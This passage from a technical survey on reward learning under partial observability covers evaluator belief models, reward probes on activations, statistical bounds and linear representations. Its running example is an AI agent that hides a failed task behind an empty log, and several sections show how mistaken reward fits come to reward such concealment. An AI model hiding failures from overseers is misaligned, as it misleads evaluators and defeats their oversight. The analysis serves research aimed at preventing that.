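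Lang and Forré call the leftover uncertainty "ambiguity", the set of all changes to the return function that would leave all feedback unchanged. A model of the evaluator is complete if there is no ambiguity, so that perfect feedback on every observation would determine every return. Completeness doesn't require a unique R. For example, if two features always occur together, both in reality and in the evaluator's beliefs, the feedback determines only the sum of their weights, but the returns depend only on that sum.

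Some mistakes make a model incomplete. If it never occurs to the evaluator that the agent might hide a failure, the believed features are (1, 0) for both logs, and no amount of feedback reveals anything about R₂. Even a little suspicion would supply the missing information. Feedback also reveals nothing about harms that the evaluator has no concept of. This is a serious limit for AI systems that know much more than their evaluators, although it doesn't apply if an unfamiliar event matters only through familiar effects, such as a race condition that matters only because it makes people lose their files.

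Even when the condition holds, small errors in the data can grow. With weights of 4 and −3, an error of 0.1 in the rating of the empty log becomes an error of 0.4 in the value of a hidden failure. In general, if each rating is off by at most δ, the return can be off by δ times the sum of the absolute values of the aᵢ, which here is 7δ. The weights get larger as the evaluator becomes less suspicious, because the feedback then depends only weakly on R₂.

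Errors in the belief model can be worse. Suppose the researcher still assumes that the evaluator assigns a 25% probability to a hidden failure, but the evaluator assigns only 5%. The evaluator then rates an empty log at 0.95·2 − 0.05·3 = 1.75. When the researcher solves for the reward using 25%, the result is R₂ = +1, so the learned reward favours hiding failures.

Extra observations provide a partial check. If the evaluator sees a third kind of log and believes (0.5, 0.5), the weights (2, −3) predict a rating of −0.5. A very different rating shows that something is wrong, but doesn't by itself show whether the fault is in the belief model or in the assumption that values are linear.

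### Covering models

Nobody has a list of the features that a real evaluator uses, let alone their believed strengths. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A substitute model with its own features λ̂(ξ) and ε̂(o) covers the true model if, whatever the evaluator's weights, some weights R̂ on the new features reproduce both the returns and the feedback:

⟨λ̂(ξ), R̂⟩ = G(ξ) for every behaviour ξ, and ⟨ε̂(o), R̂⟩ = G_O(o) for every observation o

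The substitute's features don't have to match human concepts, and it can have far more of them than the evaluator does.

If the substitute covers the true model and is also complete, any weights that fit the feedback give the correct returns. The fitted weights and the R̂ that covering guarantees give the same feedback, so their difference gives zero feedback on every observation. By completeness, that difference also gives zero return for every behaviour, so the fitted weights give the same returns as R̂ even if the weights themselves differ.

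A linear ontology translation is one way to obtain covering. An ontology here is the set of features in which a model describes the world, and the translation is a single matrix T that turns the substitute's features into the evaluator's:

λ(ξ) = Tλ̂(ξ) and ε(o) = Tε̂(o)

The right weights are then R̂ = TᵀR, since ⟨λ̂(ξ), TᵀR⟩ = ⟨Tλ̂(ξ), R⟩ = G(ξ), and the same step works for the feedback. If λ̂ and ε̂ are activations, each row of T is a linear probe for one human concept, so the existence of T is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The same T must also work for both representations, so a direction that encodes "the program works" in λ̂, the representation of the full behaviour, must encode "the evaluator thinks the program works" in ε̂.

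Adding features to a model makes it more likely to be covering, because some weighted sum of the features is more likely to reproduce the evaluator's values. But each new feature can also make the model incomplete by adding a weight that the feedback doesn't determine. For example, a model with a separate feature for every possible behaviour covers any evaluator who reports expected returns, but the feedback can't determine the value of a behaviour that the evaluator never suspects.

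### The reward-probe proposal

A pretrained model's activations are an obvious candidate for a rich set of features, and Lang and Forré propose using them as follows.

1. Give a foundation model (a large pretrained model such as a language model) the full record of what the AI did, and take the activations as λ̂(ξ).
2. Adapt the model so that it understands the situation as the human evaluator does, for example with a prompt that describes the evaluator. Give it only what the evaluator saw, and take the activations as ε̂(o).
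3. Collect the evaluator's feedback on each o and fit a linear reward probe w so that w·ε̂(o) matches it.
4. Apply the same w to the activations for the full behaviour. The reward for ξ is w·λ̂(ξ).

The evaluator rates the empty log, and the probe learns to score a representation of the evaluator's belief that the program probably works. In the last step, the probe scores a representation in which the agent has failed and hidden the failure. If the directions in the two representations match and the feedback is varied enough, the probe gives the score the evaluator would have given with full knowledge.

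The proposal differs from ordinary reward modelling only in the second and fourth steps. An ordinary reward model that sees the full behaviour and trains on the evaluator's ratings learns to predict the evaluator's mistakes too. Fitting the probe to what the evaluator sees, rather than to the full behaviour, removes the incentive to learn those mistakes.

Lang and Forré treat a model that mimics an evaluator's beliefs as speculative, and they call the whole proposal "preliminary" in the abstract of the published version. The last step also relies on the foundation model representing the full behaviour correctly. If the agent can deceive that model too, w·λ̂(ξ) scores the model's mistaken representation of the behaviour.

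### Choices instead of ratings

The theory so far assumes that evaluators report numbers. With preference pairs, adding a constant c to all the feedback fits the choices equally well, and the transfer multiplies that constant. If λ(ξ) = a₁ε(o₁) + … + aₘε(oₘ), the computed return is

a₁(G_O(o₁) + c) + … + aₘ(G_O(oₘ) + c) = G(ξ) + c·(a₁ + … + aₘ)

The error is harmless only if the aᵢ have the same sum for every behaviour. The earlier condition on totals ensures this. If the entries of every λ(ξ) and every ε(o) add up to the same nonzero total, the aᵢ must sum to 1, so the error is c for every behaviour.

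In the software example, the evaluator's choices between the two logs can establish that the successful test run is worth 1.25 more than the empty log. Weights of (2, −3) and (6, 1) both give that difference, and both make a working program worth 5 more than a hidden failure. An agent that fails and reports it has features (0, 0), so its return is 0 under either set of weights. Reporting the failure is therefore worth 3 more than hiding it under the first weights but 1 less under the second, and the evaluator's choices can't determine which is right.

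Asking evaluators to compare more kinds of observations can fix this. We can rank two behaviours from choices alone only if their difference λ(ξ) − λ(ξ′) is a weighted sum of differences ε(o) − ε(o′) between observations that people compared. Here, it would be enough to have evaluators compare an openly reported failure with the successful test run. Their choices would show a gap of 2, which rules out the second set of weights.

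### Whether activations can follow an evaluator's beliefs

The belief-mimicking step is the least certain part of the proposal, and a failure there would be hard to notice. Suppose the adapted model keeps its own estimate that an empty log hides a failure with probability 60%, while the evaluator's estimate is 25%. Fitting a rating of 0.75 to features (0.4, 0.6) then gives R₂ ≈ −0.08. The probe fits the two ratings perfectly but treats hidden failures as almost harmless. A model that recognizes hidden failures better than the evaluator does therefore makes the learned reward worse, unless the researcher can get it to represent the evaluator's misunderstanding.

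Prompting a model to mimic an evaluator may not change what the model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes and behavioural tests to measure whether models took on the beliefs of characters they played, where those beliefs conflict with the modern consensus, such as Aristotle's on whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompts, examples in the context and supervised fine-tuning changed what the models said but changed their representation of truth very little. Open Character Training produced a small shift, clearest in the larger model. Only emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to a model's general conduct, produced a large shift, and it affected a broad range of beliefs. Mimicking an evaluator requires a precise shift that leaves the model wrong about this log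 and right about most other things.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a model reading a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, its representations of factuality flipped back and forth with the role it was playing. The paper attributes this to role-play rather than a deeper change in the model's beliefs. Role-play would be good enough for a reward probe, which needs activations that reflect the evaluator's view, whether or not the model holds that view. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that how much a model believes a prompt may depend on how plausible the prompt is.

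The flips could also undermine the last step of the proposal, which requires the belief-mimicking model to change what it represents about the situation while keeping the directions in which it represents it. If the direction for truth can reverse within a conversation, weights fitted in one context may have the wrong sign in another. The full record of an AI agent's behaviour may contain the kind of long exchange that causes such reversals.

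The position in the text where the probe reads the activations may also matter. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Their models could correctly answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup's actual color. The researchers conclude that the stored value ("blue") carries no mark of whose belief it is, and that the model separates belief from reality at the question, where it selects which value to use. If models represent an evaluator's beliefs about an AI agent in the same way, a probe on the log's activations would miss them. A probe that reads the activations just after a question about what the evaluator thinks would be more likely to detect them.

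No published work seems to test the full proposal, but some examines parts of the problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a human study in which people's preferences depended on what they believed the AI agent could do. Two people who watch the same behaviour and want the same outcome can therefore choose differently. In Lang and Forré's terms, ε has to depend on the evaluator's expectations as well as on o, or differences in expectations will be fitted as differences in values. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* takes a simpler approach, adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for what annotators know. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves error bounds for rewards that depend on estimated beliefs about a hidden state, but these are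 the learning system's beliefs, so the bounds don't address mistaken evaluators.

### What changes without linearity

Lang and Forré leave nonlinear models and nonlinear probes to future work. A small example that isn't in their paper shows what is at stake. Let a and b be two yes-or-no features, and let the value include their product:

v = k + αa + βb + γab

Suppose that evaluators have rated cases with (a, b) equal to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that they understood each one perfectly. These ratings determine k, α and β. But ab is zero in all three cases, so γ never affects a rating. The value of the remaining case is

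v(1, 1) = v(1, 0) + v(0, 1) − v(0, 0) + γ

and since γ can be any number, so can v(1, 1). If the researcher knows that the value is linear, γ is zero and the same three ratings determine all four values.

In the earlier example of truth and confidence, a hesitant truth was worth 1, a confident falsehood −2 and a hesitant falsehood 0. From these three values, a linear model with a constant term predicts 1 − 2 − 0 = −1 for a confident truth, which is worth 2. A quadratic model trained with a penalty on large weights makes the same prediction, because the data don't constrain γ and the penalty sets it to zero. The quadratic model can represent the correct value, but it needs at least one rating of a confident truth to learn it.

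A quadratic probe is linear in a longer list of features, the original activations and all their products, so the transfer proof applies to it with a stricter coverage condition. At width 4,096, the feedback has to determine 8,394,752 coefficients instead of a linear probe's 4,096. Without further assumptions, each comparison can fix at most one combination of coefficients. The 40,000 pairs in Kirin's study could therefore fix less than 0.5% of the quadratic probe's coefficients.

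More ratings help only if the new examples contain the right combinations of features. With ten yes-or-no features, eleven ratings determine a linear value with a constant term, one for a case with no features and one for each feature alone. Allowing for pairwise products takes 45 more ratings, one for each pair of features together. In practice a researcher can assume that few products matter or that the coefficients are small, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

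Highly flexible probes lose even more. The feedback determines a behaviour's return if the reward functions that the researcher considers possible agree on that behaviour whenever they agree on the rated beliefs. If any function is possible, this happens only when the behaviour's true features exactly match beliefs that someone has rated. The software agent's evaluator believed (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25), and a hidden failure has true features (0, 1). A linear probe extrapolates from the two ratings to the hidden failure, but a large neural network could give the failure any value and still fit both ratings.

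Limiting how fast the reward can change narrows the range of possible values but doesn't replace linearity. Suppose the reward changes by at most 4 per unit of distance in feature space. The hidden failure lies 1.06 units from the beliefs about the empty log, which have a value of 0.75, so its value must be within 4.24 of that, or between about −3.5 and 5. That range includes the correct value of −3, but also values that would reward the agent for hiding failures.

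Uncertain evaluators cause a further problem for nonlinear values. A linear value depends only on the mean of an evaluator's beliefs, so an evaluator who is certain that x = 1 reports the same value as one who thinks x is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the value is x², the certain evaluator reports 1 and the uncertain one reports an expected value of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. This gap equals the variance of the uncertain evaluator's beliefs about x.

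Products of two features have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator gives a and b each a 50% probability. The expected value of ab is 0.5 if the evaluator thinks they occur together or not at all, 0 if it thinks exactly one of them occurs, and 0.25 if it thinks they are independent. The average beliefs about a and b are the same in all three cases. If the belief-mimicking activations encode only these averages, a quadratic probe multiplies them and gets 0.25 every time.

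The activations would need to encode what the evaluator believes about the combination. If they had a direction for "a and b together" whose strength was the evaluator's expectation of that combination, a linear probe could read it and the original theorem would apply. There is also no problem if evaluators settle on one account of what happened and rate that, because there is then nothing to average. For an evaluator who remains unsure, a nonlinear probe requires more varied feedback and a more detailed model of the evaluator's mind than a linear probe does.

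## Statistical theory: how much data each kind of probe needs

The coverage condition describes what perfect feedback can determine. Real datasets are finite and contain mistakes, so a probe can be wrong even about cases the data cover. Its error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best probe in the family, which a researcher would find with unlimited data. Estimation error is the additional error from having only n comparisons.

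Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, write this split for preference data. Let l(r) be the expected log-likelihood of people's choices under a reward r, and l̂(r) its average over the sample. If r* is the true reward and r̂ the best fit to the sample from a family F, then

l(r*) − l(r̂) ≤ 2 · max |l(r) − l̂(r)| + min [l(r*) − l(r)]

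where the maximum and the minimum run over all r in F. The first term bounds the estimation error, which grows with the size of the family and shrinks with n. The second is the approximation error, which more data can't reduce. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that it vanishes if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the family contains the true reward.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off in a simulation with ten input variables, a wavy reward function and 16,384 training comparisons. They tried networks from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep. Increasing the network size led to better choices up to a point, then worse ones, but many sizes in between did about equally well.

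### The bound for linear probes

For the i-th pair, let xᵢ = h_A − h_B be the difference in activations. Let w* be the true weights and ŵ the weights that make the observed choices most likely. The average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over all n pairs is the covariance matrix S, which records how much the pairs vary in each direction. It defines a way to measure the size of an error v in the weights:

‖v‖_S = √(v·Sv), so ‖v‖_S² is the average of (v·xᵢ)² over the pairs

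This covariance-weighted norm of ŵ − w* is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps on the training pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that if the true reward is linear, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_(S+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here C is a constant, B limits the length of the weight vector and λ is any positive number. If the pairs vary in every direction, λ can be zero. The error then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. At width 4,096 with 40,000 pairs, √(d/n) is 0.32.

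The factor γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap considered in the bound. It is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. Because the bound contains γ², it requires about 1,400 times as many pairs for a gap of 5 as for a gap of 0. More pairs are needed because people almost always choose the better response when the gap is large, so their choices give little information about its exact size.

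No method can improve on a squared error of order d/n for every possible w*, but the error can be lower when w* is sparse. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable rate is k·log(d/k)/n. With k = 50 and d = 4,096, this reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 19, ignoring constants. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights comes close to this rate under an additional condition on S. However, a property that a network encodes as a direction usually involves many coordinates, so even a reward that depends on few properties may have no sparse w. Sparsity is more plausible after a change of coordinates that gives each property its own axis.

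### Directions the data never vary

Zhu and colleagues give a small example in which the bound does not constrain one of the weights. Two responses have activations (1, 1) and (1, 0), so their difference is (0, 1) and ‖v‖_S = |v₂|. Any error in the first weight, however large, has size zero in this norm. The bound can therefore be tiny while the probe is badly wrong about any new response with a different first coordinate.

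Directions that vary only a little cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose pairs typically differ by 1 in accuracy and by 0.1 in warmth, independently. Then ‖v‖_S² = v₁² + 0.01v₂². A bound of 0.1 guarantees that the accuracy weight is within 0.1 of the truth but allows the warmth weight to be off by 1. Learning both weights to within 0.1 takes 100 times as many pairs of the same kind, or pairs that differ more in warmth. For a new pair with difference x, the error in the predicted gap is at most

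‖ŵ − w*‖_S · √(x·S⁻¹x)

and the second factor is large when x points in a direction that the training pairs rarely explored.

This is dangerous when someone uses the probe to pick the highest-scoring response, because a poorly covered response can score high by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. They then subtract a penalty proportional to the second factor above, so that poorly covered responses need a higher fitted reward to be picked. This "pessimistic" rule makes the loss in the same problem shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

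Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured coverage on real data using a quantity they call "connectivity". It is the smallest ratio, over any two reward functions, of their squared difference on the compared pairs to their squared difference on the test distribution. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. They trained linear probes on frozen activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the probes on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, after relabeling those pairs with a stronger reward model.

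| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Probes do better on SHP than on the two safety-focused datasets, even though SHP has the smallest reward gaps. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's better connectivity. Four datasets are weak evidence, since they also differ in topic and in who made the judgements. Probes also do slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF than on HH-RLHF, despite PKU-SafeRLHF having about a quarter of the connectivity.

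### Convexity and the effect of a penalty

The curvature of a linear probe's average loss in a direction v is the average of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the predicted chance of the choice in pair i. This is never negative, which is why the loss is convex. It is zero if v·xᵢ = 0 for every pair, which makes the loss flat in any direction that the data never vary. The undetermined zero point of the reward creates a similar flat direction when each item has its own score instead of activations, and *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) offers a quadratic penalty as one remedy.

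Adding (λ/2)|w|² to the average loss raises the curvature by λ in every direction, which leaves exactly one minimizer. At that minimum, the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty:

λŵ = average of (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ

with each xᵢ written as the chosen response minus the rejected one. The fitted weights are therefore a weighted sum of the differences in the data, and they have no component in a direction that never varies. In the example with activations (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first weight is exactly zero. If its true value is 5, it stays wrong by 5 however many pairs people judge. A unique minimizer is useful because two researchers with the same data and penalty will get the same probe, but the uniqueness comes from the penalty and adds no information about people's preferences.

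### The bound for neural networks

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a bound for neural networks that turn fixed embeddings into rewards. Their theorem 6 concerns the risk R, the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. This divergence is an average log-ratio of the two, and the theorem caps the log-ratio so that one overconfident prediction can't make the risk infinite. For large n,

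R ≤ C · L · log²(n) · φₙ, where φₙ is proportional to n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

L is the number of layers, and C includes the cap. The theorem makes three kinds of assumptions:

- The true reward is β-Hölder smooth in the embedding, which Sun and colleagues rescale so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. For β = 2, this roughly means that the reward's slopes and curvatures are bounded.
- The choice probabilities satisfy a "small-value bound": the chance that a compared response has less than probability t of winning is at most a constant times t^α. With α = 0 this rules out nothing, and a larger α means that fewer comparisons are lopsided.
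- The network's weights are at most 1 in absolute value, its size grows with n at a set rate, and training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Nobody can guarantee the last of these for a real network.

With α = 0 and β = 2, the rate is n^(−2/(2+d)). The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve φₙ.

| Dimension d | Rate | Increase in pairs needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
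| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 50 | n^(−1/26) | 67 million times |
| 4,096 | n^(−1/2049) | about 10⁶¹⁷ times |

For a linear probe whose assumptions hold, doubling the data halves the squared error at any dimension. For a network at width 4,096, the error bound includes the factor n^(−1/2049), where n is the number of pairs. This factor falls only from 1 to 0.995 as n goes from 1 to 40,000. The bound also includes the factor log²(n), which grows much faster than the first factor shrinks, so the whole bound gets worse with more data until n has more than a thousand digits.

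A probe that assumes only smoothness can need far more data than a linear one because of the curse of dimensionality. If ten evenly spaced points are enough to sketch a smooth function of one variable, the same spacing takes 100 points in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ in 4,096. With any realistic number of examples, almost all of the space is far from every example, and smoothness alone does little to constrain the function there. A linear function is determined everywhere by its weights, one per dimension.

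The bound has to hold for the most difficult reward that satisfies the assumptions, and human preferences may be much simpler. It shows that a suitable network learns the right choice probabilities with enough data, but it doesn't predict how well the network will do at realistic dimensions or show that a linear probe will do better.

Converting preference probabilities to rewards magnifies the error. Sun and colleagues show that the error in a reward gap is roughly the error in the preference probability p divided by p(1 − p), which multiplies it by 4 when p = 0.5 and by about 100 when p = 0.99. They therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Luo and colleagues bound regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score, and their guarantee improves when the best response wins clearly. In general, the bound is proportional to the cube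 root of the squared reward error, but it approaches the squared error itself as the best response becomes unmistakable. If the squared error is 0.001, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.001, ignoring constants. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' advice because close comparisons help to measure a reward gap, while a large gap leaves more room for error when choosing the best response.

### Nonlinear probes of fixed size

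Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear probes also covers the full quadratic probe if d, the number of coefficients, is set to 8.4 million. Guaranteeing the same error then takes about 2,050 times as many pairs as a linear probe needs. A nonlinear probe needs far less data than this if the researcher assumes a particular form for the reward.

For other families, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound that depends only on the number N of candidate reward functions. If the true reward is one of them and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared errors in the reward gaps add up to at most 2e·log(N/δ) over the n training pairs. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 2¹⁶ values, so log N is proportional to the number of weights. The network in the first section with 256 hidden units has 256 times as many weights as a linear probe, so it needs about 256 times as many pairs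 for the same guarantee. This is a large increase, but far below 10⁶¹⁷. The lower requirement depends on the assumption that a network of exactly this form gives the true reward.

Recovering a network's weights is a different problem from predicting its rewards. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, but the extended bound includes a curvature term that doesn't shrink as the sample size n grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed.

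### Low intrinsic dimension

Activations with 4,096 coordinates may vary along far fewer directions. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie near a low-dimensional surface. For linear probes, Yao and colleagues show that the best possible error depends on the rank of S (the number of independent directions in which the pairs differ), not on the number of coordinates. If the differences span only 500 directions, a linear probe has about 500 weights to learn.

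A nonlinear method may benefit more, because the surface may be curved. A single curve can span hundreds of directions, giving S a high rank even though one number locates each point on the curve. Theorem 6, as Sun and colleagues state it, doesn't capture this benefit because its rate uses the full width of the embedding.

Researchers can also reduce the dimension before fitting a probe, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most and needs no preference labels. Reducing 4,096 coordinates to ten changes the rate in the theorem from n^(−1/2049) to n^(−1/6). However, this may discard a direction that people care about if activations vary little along it. Discarding it would replace estimation error with approximation error, which more data cannot reduce.

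### Label noise

Human labels are often wrong even when a true reward exists. Sun and colleagues consider two responses to a prompt whose rewards are independent Gaussian draws with variance σ². An annotator picks the better response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the size of the reward gap and β now denotes the annotator's precision rather than smoothness.

| β²σ² | Correct labels |
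|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Label quality depends only on the product β²σ², so more varied responses improve the labels as much as more careful annotators do. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparing responses to different prompts raises the share of correct labels, because the reward gaps tend to be larger.

If 67.5% of labels are correct, a dataset of 40,000 pairs contains about 13,000 wrong labels. A probe flexible enough to fit every label will learn these mistakes too. If all labels were equally likely to be correct, each would carry about 0.09 bits of information, or about 3,600 bits in total. That is less than one bit per weight for a linear probe at width 4,096, and far less for the network with 256 hidden units, which has over a million weights.

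Noise increases estimation error but doesn't change how well the family could approximate the true reward. For pairs that are close in reward, the mean squared error in the reward gaps is roughly

A + 4k/(β²n)

where A is the approximation error and k the number of weights. Suppose A is 0.2 for a linear probe and zero for the low-rank quadratic with 69,656 weights. With β = 1, the quadratic becomes more accurate at about 1.3 million pairs. With β = 0.5, it takes 5.2 million. Penalties on the weights and low intrinsic dimension can bring these numbers down a lot, but the pattern remains that noisier labels postpone the point at which a richer probe pays off.

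Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous labels by resetting the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs to values between 0.4 and 0.6. As this share rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. They used only one network size, so the experiment doesn't show which size gives the lowest regret when labels are ambiguous.

### When the true reward is curved

With unlimited data, a linear probe fitted to a curved reward settles on the best linear compromise for the pairs that people compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

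the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the probe's, over the compared pairs

A pair counts more the more often it appears, and not at all if it never appears. When choices are nearly even, the divergence is about one eighth of the squared error in the reward gap, so the fit resembles ordinary least squares.

In the earlier example, people like answers of about 200 words. Suppose the true reward for an answer of x hundred words is 4x − x², so that answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words are worth 3, 4, 3 and 0. The weight a linear probe puts on length depends on which answers people compared.

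| Lengths compared | True gap (longer minus shorter) | Fitted weight per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 1 | 1 |
| 200 and 300 words | −1 | −1 |
| 300 and 400 words | −3 | −3 |

People's preferences don't change between the rows. If 75% of the pairs are of the first kind and 25% are of the second, the weight is 0.47. A probe fitted only to the first kind predicts that people choose 400 words over 200 88% of the time, but they actually do so 2% of the time. A probe with an x² term fits all three rows, but it needs at least two kinds of pair to determine its two weights.

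Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence in a simulation with choices that no reward could reproduce exactly. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error between the learned reward and the reward that best approximates these choices fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Almost no uncertainty remained in the learned reward, but its predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model.

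The way researchers construct pairs can also introduce curvature. A common method samples N responses and pairs the best with another one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a version in which the rejected response is an independent sample. If each individual response is rare, their formula for the learned reward is approximately

(N − 1) · log F + constant

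where F is the share of sampled responses that are no better than this one. The ranking is correct, but the scale is not the original one. With N = 4, moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 4.8 to the reward, while moving from the median to the 90th percentile adds only 1.8. Even if the original reward is a weighted sum of the activations, this new target generally isn't, so a linear probe may not reproduce the ranking.

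A close fit to the choices doesn't guarantee the right reward either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers choices affected by a bias b that depends only on the response, such as a pull towards eye-catching formatting. The Bradley–Terry model can fit these choices perfectly, but the reward it learns is the true reward times a constant, plus b. A nonlinear probe would learn the same bias, because b can't be separated from the true reward using the choices alone.

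### Choosing which pairs to compare

Researchers who can choose the pairs need fewer labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference x has the largest x·(S + λI)⁻¹x, meaning the difference that the earlier data cover worst. A refinement also accounts for how uncertain the answer is, because a comparison adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that an informative pair has a large difference in features and an outcome that isn't nearly certain.

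A comparison is more informative when the two responses differ more and when the outcome is less certain, but a large difference often makes the outcome obvious. Suppose two responses differ by t along a direction where the reward rises by 1 per unit, and the better response wins with probability p. The information about that direction is t²p(1 − p), which is 0.20 at t = 1, peaks at 0.44 near t = 2.4 and falls to 0.09 at t = 6. At the peak, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

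*Reviving The Classics* (2025) extends this method to nonlinear rewards. It treats the inputs to a reward network's final linear layer as the features and applies the linear formulas to them. One of its criteria, D-optimal design, picks pairs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, which favours sets of pairs that cover many directions. The formulas leave out uncertainty about the earlier layers, so they can miss a feature that those layers haven't yet learned to represent.

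Other methods use the whole network to choose comparisons. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) replaces the usual linear reward with a neural network in problems where a system repeatedly picks two options and learns which one a person prefers. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) retrains such a network after each round and uses it to select the next comparison. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a distribution over reward models and picks the pair whose label is expected to reveal most about which model is right. This favours pairs for which plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions over pairs for which every model predicts near-even odds.

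In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot works out which reward features its existing data leave undetermined, then asks people to compare movements that differ in those features. For a language model, this would mean finding or writing responses that differ along the undetermined directions in its representations, since choosing from a fixed pool can't supply variation that the pool lacks.

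Active selection also changes what a linear probe converges to if the true reward is curved. In the length example, pairs that differ a lot in length give the most information about a linear model's single weight, so a selection rule would tend to choose them. Comparing only 100 with 400 words gives a weight of −1, and the probe then scores 100 words above 200, although people prefer 200. The extra labels make the weight more precise but don't reveal the mistake unless the researcher uses some of them on pairs that test whether the reward is linear.

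## Probing studies: are features linear in the activations?

The error bound for linear probes assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the activations. Even if people's values are additive, this assumption fails when the network uses something other than directions to encode the features they value. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", but the papers don't all use it for the same claim.

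The strong form of the hypothesis holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. A single clear counterexample refutes it, and Lee and colleagues list several. The weak form holds that networks represent some features this way, which counterexamples can't refute because it doesn't specify which features. Neither form is enough to determine whether a particular model encodes politeness as a direction.

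Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature f and one distribution of inputs. The model represents f linearly there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average loss of W·h(x) + b as a prediction of f(x) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. Whether the model uses the direction is a separate question, and answering it takes an intervention: changing the activations along the direction should change the output to match. A reward probe needs only a direction that predicts people's judgements, whether or not the model uses it.

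### Where linear probes succeed

Many of the directions that researchers have found represent features that can affect whether people like a reply. The survey lists truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, persuasion and the sentiment of film reviews, in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 70B. This is good evidence that features a linear reward probe could combine are themselves linear, though each result has been shown only for the models, layers and datasets tested.

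How well a linear probe works depends heavily on the layer, and probes tend to work best in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, both probing and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output) worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues call this an open problem, because the theoretical arguments for linear features cover only the last layer. Reward heads usually read the last layer, so a probe on an earlier layer may find features that are closer to linear.

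Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how it is defined. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. But linear probes for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. Let m be 1 if the stone belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The stone's colour is the product mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A network can represent m and t linearly without representing their product linearly.

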